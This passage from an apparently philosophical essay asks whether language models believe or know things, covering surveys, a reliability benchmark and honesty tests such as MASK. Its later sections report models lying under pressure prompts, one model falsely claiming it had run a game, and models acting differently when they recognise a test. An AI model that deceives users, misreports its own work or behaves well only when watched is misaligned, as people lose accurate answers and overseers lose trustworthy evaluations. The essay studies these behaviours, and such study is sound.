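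Later training can change the standard if people reward answers for being true. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera could have the same effect, and so could training text that someone selected *because* it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe, which may not tie the training closely enough to the truth.

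The argument against models with only the first stage of training seems to rule out human beliefs too. Evolution didn't select for truth as such in people either, yet someone who mistakes rustling leaves for a predator has a false belief, even if such false alarms helped our ancestors survive. Perhaps a model's states can have truth as their standard in the same way.

Having truth as a standard is also not enough for belief. A false dictionary entry is defective because it is false, but a dictionary has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, since they describe the standard as only a minimal requirement. But then, in this respect, the later training gives a model nothing that a dictionary lacks. The model differs from a dictionary because it uses its information to do things, such as answering a question that nobody foresaw.

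This matters for knowledge only if knowledge requires belief. Someone might think that an unconfident examinee can know a date without believing it, and could then say that a model can also know something without believing it.

### Instrumental and tacit knowledge

Some philosophers distinguish kinds of knowledge instead of giving a simple yes or no. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, which consists in having certain abilities. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, which they connect with structured models of how the world works. On their view, a language model can have worldly knowledge to the degree that its abilities rely on such a world model. They expect this degree to reflect a trade-off between the resources needed to model the world and the demands of the task.

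One advantage of defining instrumental knowledge by abilities is that someone who doubts that models have beliefs can still distinguish a model that reliably gets the capital of Mongolia right from one that guesses.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to the whole project of attributing knowledge to language models. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The people who make and use these tools have the knowledge, and they think the same is true of language models. They add that psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" differently, to mean what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions. Suppose you see lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red repeatedly. You may soon be able to predict the next colour without understanding that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would make them stop.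 Goddu and colleagues argue that prediction, however good, can't provide an understanding of what it is to make something happen.

The last point has some force against a model that has only ever predicted text, but less against one that works in a coding environment, where it changes a program, runs it, sees the test fail and tries a different change. Such a model gets information about the effects of its actions, the kind of information that Goddu and colleagues say prediction leaves out. They would answer that the model doesn't really *do* anything, because it performs only our tasks and none of its own. But an accountant who prepares a client's tax return is performing the client's task, and she knows what the client owes. She has aims of her own in the rest of her life, but it isn't obvious why she would need those aims in order to know about the tax.

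In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding argues that language models can have *tacit knowledge*, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. People have tacit knowledge of their language's grammar even if they can't state its rules. Davies set three constraints, which Budding calls semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. The third requires, roughly, that a system's responses have a common inner cause when they follow a pattern. Block's machine would fail it, because each of its replies has a separate entry. Davies denied that neural networks could satisfy the constraints, but Budding argues that certain features of language models' architecture allow them to.

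If she is right, a model's inner states can explain its answers much as speakers' grasp of grammar explains what they say. But none of these constraints seems to require truth. A single state that led a model to treat Sydney as the capital of Australia in every answer could be as systematic as one that led it to treat Canberra as the capital. So for facts about the world, tacit knowledge in this sense seems closer to tacit belief.

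### Five definitions and a survey

Even when everyone agrees about what a model does, whether it knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions from philosophy to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate general statements of the definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

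| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and all that follows from it, without contradiction | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes p and has a justification that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
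| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about p and the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Fierro and colleagues illustrated the differences between the definitions with a small model, Llama-3-8B, and the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. It doesn't know that platypuses are mammals by the first definition, because its answers contradict one another. It does by the second, because it gave correct reasons involving fur and milk when asked for an explanation. It also does by the fifth, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

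The first definition is far too strict here. It requires a knower to believe everything that follows from what she knows, which is the result the computer scientists found unwelcome, and nobody could meet that condition. Many people know that a platypus is a mammal but would still say, without thinking, that mammals don't lay eggs.

The table shows philosophers overwhelmingly rejecting the third definition, which Fierro and colleagues attribute to Williamson. Someone could reject that definition and still accept everything in *Knowledge and its Limits*, because it leaves out what is most important to Williamson, the principle that whatever someone knows is true (factivity). Fierro and colleagues describe the definition as making truth relative to the agent, and they drop factivity when they state it in logical notation. On one reading they consider, a model would know whatever it says.

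Only 11 per cent of the philosophers said that language models had knowledge at the time, while 54 per cent said they did not. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no. In both groups, more people thought that language models could have knowledge in theory (24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists). These opinions date from 2024 and concern models much weaker than those of late 2026. Fierro and colleagues also recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the respondents may not be typical of either profession.

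### Right once and right every time

The argument that a model has knowledge because it answers correctly requires the model to be reliable. The usual measure of reliability is how often it is right on a single try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding measure in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming, and three close variants of each, for a total of 544 questions. They ran 18 models six times on every question.

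The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right on all of 16 tries, four for each question in a family. If a model is right on *c* of its six runs of a question, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways of choosing four things from *n*. This is 1 if all six runs are right but only 5 ÷ 15, or a third, if one is wrong. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. The five best models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, ranging from 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

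The single-try figure can't show whether a model knows the answers, because it doesn't distinguish knowledge from luck. Suppose one model always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and the other three wrong, while a second has a 97 per cent chance of getting each question right. Both will score about 97 per cent on a single try, but the second could have got any of the questions wrong. If they answered every question four times, the first would be right every time on 97 per cent of them, and the second on only 89 per cent (0.97⁴). The five best models averaged about 96 per cent, so they are much more like the first model. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the family measure came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

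Repeating a question isn't enough to rule out luck, though. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a well-known puzzle in which a crucial detail had changed. Such a model might get the original puzzle right every time, but only in the way that a thermostat stuck at 18 degrees is right when the room happens to be at 18, since it would have given the same answer if the facts had been different. A test for knowledge that excludes luck therefore has to require success on altered versions of the question too, because only they can reveal this problem.

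A single mistake in 16 tries counts against all four questions in a family, so the 86 per cent is not the share of questions to which the models know the answers. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Together they got it wrong on 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions combined drew only 11 wrong answers. A model that can't answer one question may still know the answers to the other three, just as a child who miscounts eleven mugs may know that there are four on another table. For the best models, the share of answers reliable enough for knowledge is therefore probably between 86 and 96 per cent.

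That proportion comes from questions that Kelly and colleagues chose partly because some model got them wrong, so it should be higher for ordinary questions of the same kind. The benchmark also tests perception and simple reasoning much more than memory. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and a model that miscounts the keys on a ring may still know the capital of Mongolia.

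People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people tried each of the original problems once, without calculators or other help, and were right 91 per cent of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had discarded the problems that fewer than three of the four solved. Cappelen and Dever warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind, and point out that nobody draws this conclusion about children. The warning is fair, and a model's mistakes about mugs don't show that it knows nothing. But they do count against saying that it knows how many mugs are in the next photograph.

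A person or machine that declines to answer a question may still know the answer, so some failures are not evidence of ignorance. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6 per cent of its runs, which lowered its score on the family measure from 67.4 to 63 per cent.

How long a model reasons before answering can also greatly affect its accuracy. On the mathematical families, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55 per cent on a low reasoning setting and 97.5 per cent on a high one, while its score on the visual families barely changed. The weights were the same on both settings, so if knowledge requires reliability, what a model knows can depend on how long it reasons as well as on its weights. An instance that has worked through a sum may know the answer, whereas another that replied at once would have been right only by luck.

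## Cases where the two accounts disagree about a machine

A model's knowledge can also depend on events that have nothing to do with the model. In the four cases below, we assume for now that a model can have both beliefs and knowledge.

### A mayor who has left office

Engineers finish training a model in June, and a user asks it who is mayor of her town. It answers "Okafor", which is right. In September Okafor resigns and Lind takes over. The user asks again, and the model still answers "Okafor". Nobody has changed its weights and the prompt is the same, so apart from any random choices, the model performs the same computation both times.

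On a belief-based account, the model believes in both June and September that Okafor is mayor, and the only change is that Okafor has left office. On a knowledge-based account, the model knew in June who the mayor was, and by September it no longer does. An internalist about attitudes can agree that the model has lost this knowledge, but won't count the loss as a change in its state of mind.

Both accounts predict the same answer in September, but they differ when the model does something that takes longer. Suppose it has to arrange a meeting with the mayor and checks the town's website before writing. If we know only that it believes Okafor is mayor, we can't tell whether it will still believe this after the check. If it *knows* that he is, we can expect the website to list him as mayor and the model to keep its belief. An observer who knew what the model believed and what was on the website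 could predict just as much without attributing knowledge to the model.

Whether the model loses knowledge in September depends on exactly what it believed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives both models a "knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, which is roughly where their training text stops. A model that allows for its cutoff might answer that Okafor was mayor as of June. It still knows this in September, because his resignation doesn't change who was mayor in June.

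It is less clear when the model stops knowing that Okafor is mayor. Suppose he nearly resigned in July. The model would have given the same answer if he had resigned, so perhaps from then on it was right only by luck. This is less likely with a mayor at the start of a secure four-year term than with the manager of a struggling football club. The difference between knowing and being right by luck matters to a user deciding whether to turn on web search, but not to someone who only wants to predict the model's answer.

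### A true answer from an unreliable page

A user asks a model with a browser when a village bridge opened. The model finds a website that invents dates to fill gaps in local history. The site gives 1874, which happens to be correct, and the model repeats it.

On a belief-based account, the model has a true belief that the bridge opened in 1874 and will use it like any other belief, for example by putting the date in a timeline. On a knowledge-based account, the model doesn't know when the bridge opened. The difference doesn't affect the timeline, but it matters if the user asks about ten more bridges and the model goes back to the same site. If a third of the site's dates are right, she should expect only three or four correct answers. Hearing that the model had a true belief about the first bridge wouldn't warn her of this.

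To predict whether the model will keep its answer after checking, we need to know what it will check, as well as that it lacks knowledge. If it looks up the bridge in the county archive, it will find 1874 confirmed and will then know the date. If it checks the site's other dates instead, it will find mistakes and may withdraw a correct answer.

### Two searches for the same fault

A program that prints invoices sometimes charges a cent too much because of a fault in the code that converts currencies. One software agent has run the program and seen it produce a wrong invoice, so it knows that there is a fault somewhere. A second agent has only read a report that the code that calculates tax is faulty. That code is fine, and the person who wrote the report had misread a correct invoice. The second agent therefore believes, correctly, that the program contains a fault, but doesn't know it.

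Both accounts predict that both agents will start searching. The knowledge-based account also predicts that the first agent will search longer, for the same reason as with the burglars. Once the second agent has read the tax code and found nothing wrong, it may well report that the program is fine.

Engineers can copy agents, so they could test this more cleanly on agents than on burglars. They could run 100 copies of each agent, pause each copy when it finishes with the tax code, and ask a duplicate of it whether the program has a fault. Suppose that every copy that had stopped believing in the fault gave up, and that the results were as follows.

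| What the agent had to go on | Still believe there is a fault | Keep searching |
|---|---|---|
| It saw a wrong invoice | 90 | 81 |
| It read the false report | 40 | 36 |

Knowing about the fault at the start would then more than double the chance of a long search. But in both groups, 90 per cent of the copies that still believed in the fault kept searching, so the initial knowledge would have made a long search more likely by sustaining the belief. If, among the copies that still believed, those that had seen the wrong invoice were more persistent, a belief-based account would need another explanation, perhaps that they were more confident.

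Logins reports a widely accepted principle that something is a genuine state of mind only if we can't explain action without it. If these invented results showed that the agent's knowledge fails this test, the beliefs that the agents started with would fail it too, as he argued against Kipper.

Agents usually keep a log, which counts against the need to appeal to knowledge here. An engineer who reads "ran the program, total was one cent too high" can predict a long search from that entry alone. People who watch burglars seldom have such a record of the burglars' grounds for belief, so they have more use for the word "knows". An instruction to keep looking until the budget runs out could also remove the difference between the two agents.

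### A true statement that the model takes to be false

A shop tells its sales assistant, a language model, that a kettle has failed its safety test, and instructs it to reassure customers. When a customer asks about the kettle, the assistant says that the kettle passed. But the shop's information is out of date, because the laboratory repeated the test that morning and the kettle had passed.

On a belief-based account, the assistant lied, because it said the opposite of what it believed in order to convince the customer. (Some philosophers think a lie has to be false, and would say that the assistant tried to lie and failed.) The belief-based account also predicts that the assistant will say the kettle failed if someone asks when it has no reason to reassure anyone.

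A knowledge-based account has more difficulty. The assistant doesn't know that the kettle passed, and it can't know that the kettle failed, because the kettle didn't fail. An assistant that had no information about the test and guessed that the kettle had passed would also know neither of these things, but unlike the first assistant, it wouldn't be saying the opposite of what it believed.

Someone might still try to define lying by knowledge alone, in one of three ways:

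- *Saying what one knows to be false.* This leaves out the assistant, since nobody can know that a true statement is false.
- *Saying what one doesn't know to be true.* This includes every honest mistake.
- *Saying what is improbable given everything one knows.* This does include the assistant, which knows what its instructions say about the kettle. But it also includes a gambler who sincerely insists that his ticket will win. He is irrational, but he isn't lying.

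The gambler believes what he says, so he isn't lying, and the definition of lying therefore has to mention belief. Williamson can accept this, because he can explain belief as treating something as if one knew it and then use belief to define lying. But if we gave up the concept of belief and kept only knowledge, we couldn't describe dishonesty.

### Testing for honesty

The kettle example also shows why researchers can't test a model's honesty by checking whether its statements are true. The kettle passed that test, which leaves four possibilities.

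| The model believes | The model says | Is its belief accurate? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | Yes | Yes |
| Failed | Failed | No | Yes |
| Passed | Failed | Yes | No |
| Failed | Passed | No | No |

A test that compared statements with the facts would give full marks to the model in the bottom row, because its two faults cancel out, and none to the honest model that was misinformed.

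Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes before judging what it says. They define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to accept it. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent).

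1. Give the model a *pressure prompt*, written by a person, that gives it some incentive to say something false. It might have to write a press statement, for example.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no matters, ask two related questions as well. If the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief.
3. Have another language model work out which answer each reply commits the model to.
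4. Compare the statement made under pressure with the belief, to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth, to measure accuracy.

When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their results agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

The study tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

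The second correlation needs careful interpretation because the honesty score is the share of examples on which a model does *not* lie, so evasive answers and a lack of belief both raise it. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 50 of 100 examples and a large one about 90, and each contradicts 40 per cent of its beliefs. The small model tells 20 lies and scores 80, while the large one tells 36 and scores 64, though they lie equally often when they have a belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models do pass the consistency checks more often. Their results are therefore good evidence that scale alone hadn't made models more honest, but weaker evidence that it had made them less honest.

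Some newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard puts Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning turned on, at about 95 per cent and DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 53 per cent on the benchmark's 500 private examples. Scale Labs also notes that about 25 to 35 per cent of responses are evasive or come from models without a clear belief. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and around 45 per cent for Code World Model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

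The improvement hasn't been steady. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest on the public examples than the other Claude models it had released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when its instructions steered it towards such claims. It recognised in its reasoning that the claims were false, but went along with them partly because it judged them "low-harm".

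That reasoning is better evidence of lying than a mismatch between two conversations. MASK elicits the belief in one conversation and the statement in another, so an instance playing a role in the second might not hold the belief that a neutral question brings out in the first. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this worry by following GPT-4o's statements with a question meant to take it out of its role. Its answers about whether it had lied agreed with MASK's classification in 83.6 per cent of cases.

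In 27 per cent of the private examples, the instructions supply the fact, like the kettle's test result. Nobody elicits the model's belief in these cases, and the test relies on the assumption that the model believes what it was told. People also wrote the intention to mislead into the examples, and nobody checks whether the model has it.

MASK stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge", and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* likewise describes an honest model as one whose answers under pressure match its knowledge. But the test compares those answers with the model's beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. If it used knowledge, it would have to leave out every example on which the model was mistaken.

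Another danger is that training meant to make a model honest might change its beliefs instead. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) therefore elicited each model's beliefs again after training. One of its methods halved the rate at which two models lied about facts under pressure to play a role. Another method also produced low rates of lying in one of the models, but not by making it honest. That model never finished its reasoning on 32 per cent of the pressure prompts, and about a tenth of its replies answered a question it had made up.

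A model can also mislead people without contradicting a belief. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second had won decisively "in my runs", though it had no means of running anything. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into words, and the translation said that the model "never actually ran it". If the translation is accurate, the model lied about having run the game. But it may have had no belief about which strategy was better, in which case its claim that the second was better would be a bluff, which MASK wouldn't count as a lie.

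Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and acted differently because of it in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. The audits did not use MASK, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed. A high MASK score also doesn't mean that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no statistically significant link between 12 models' MASK scores and how often they won a game as the secret impostor, though 12 models are too few to rule one out.

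### Relying on an answer

A customer who wants to know whether the kettle is safe needs an assistant that knows whether it passed and will tell her. Her concern differs from that of someone testing the assistant's honesty, because an honest assistant will still mislead her if its belief is false, and a dishonest one may tell her the truth by accident.

If she learns that the assistant gets its results directly from the laboratory, she can conclude that it knows *whether* the kettle passed, even before she hears the answer. Learning only that it has a belief about the kettle would give her no reason to trust it.

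Accuracy alone can be a poor guide to when to rely on a model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions without web search. Its score, the share of questions it got right minus the share it got wrong, with refusals counting as zero, was 0.57. On 100 questions, a model could reach that score with 70 right answers, 13 wrong ones and 17 refusals, or with 78 right, 21 wrong and 1 refusal. About 84 per cent of the answers given would be right in the first case, and about 79 per cent in the second. A user who can look things up elsewhere might prefer the first model, though it gives fewer right answers, because it more often declines to answer instead of answering wrongly.

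A customer doesn't need the assistant to have knowledge, since people can learn from things that know nothing, such as the tracks in the snow that Hofweber and colleagues describe. Even if she denies that machines know anything, she can rely on the assistant if its answers depend on the laboratory's results in the right way. She would judge it by much the same criteria as a customer who thinks it has knowledge, such as where its information comes from and how easily it could have been wrong.

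### Can a sceptic about belief grant knowledge?

The cases so far have assumed that models have beliefs. It may seem that someone who doubts this could still credit them with knowledge. Engineers define a machine's knowledge without mentioning belief, and people can often judge what someone knows without first working out what she believes. In both cases, *success and tracking* seem to be what matters, meaning that the answer is right and would have been different if the facts had been. For example, when a programmer moves a function to another file, a coding agent that can read the files will give the new location, so a sceptic about machine belief could accept that the agent knows where the function is.

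The sceptic may not concede much by saying that the agent "knows" something. Logins points out that we can say a report "is right that" something has happened without attributing any attitude to the report. A thermometer is right about the temperature and also tracks it. If the sceptic means only that the agent is right and tracks the facts in this way, she has credited it with carrying useful information, which most sceptics never denied.

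On the other side there is a simple argument that doubts about belief carry over to knowledge:

1. Whoever knows something believes it.
2. Language models have no beliefs.
3. So language models know nothing.

Most philosophers accept the first premise, that knowledge requires belief, but Cappelen and Dever use it to argue the other way, from a model's knowledge to its beliefs. Both arguments use this premise, so which one to accept depends on whether we are more confident that a model knows the capital of Mongolia or that it has no beliefs.

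The first premise is that knowledge requires belief. If success and tracking are also enough for knowledge, then anything that tracks the facts has beliefs, even a thermostat. A sceptic about machine belief therefore can't accept both claims unless she denies that machines track anything.

Some doubts about whether a machine has beliefs would apply equally to whether it has knowledge, even if knowledge didn't require belief. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes John Searle's view that there is no genuine content without consciousness. If he is right, nothing in an unconscious model is about Okafor or the kettle, so the model can neither believe nor know anything about them. The objection that a model isn't an agent would also rule out both states, if only something that acts for itself can have propositional attitudes.

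Other doubts are only about belief. If believing something requires a tendency to feel surprised when it turns out to be false, a model without feelings may fall short of belief. And since Lewis defines beliefs and desires together, someone who finds the evidence for desires in models too weak also has a reason to doubt that models have beliefs. Neither doubt is a reason to deny that a model is right and tracks the facts.

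A sceptic about machine belief can therefore consistently say that a model knows something only if all of the following are true:

1. Knowing something doesn't require believing it.
2. Her reason for denying that the model has beliefs isn't also a reason for denying that it has knowledge.
3. The model meets whatever conditions she does set for knowledge, such as reliability.

Crediting a model with a belief while denying that it has knowledge requires no such premises. Anyone who thinks that models have beliefs can do this in the case of the mayor or the bridge, because a belief that is false, or true only by luck, is not knowledge.

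The claim that knowledge is more basic than belief doesn't make the two accounts disagree about a machine either. Williamson himself assumes that people believe whatever they know. If this holds for machines too, someone who accepts his theory and denies that language models have beliefs must also deny that they know anything.
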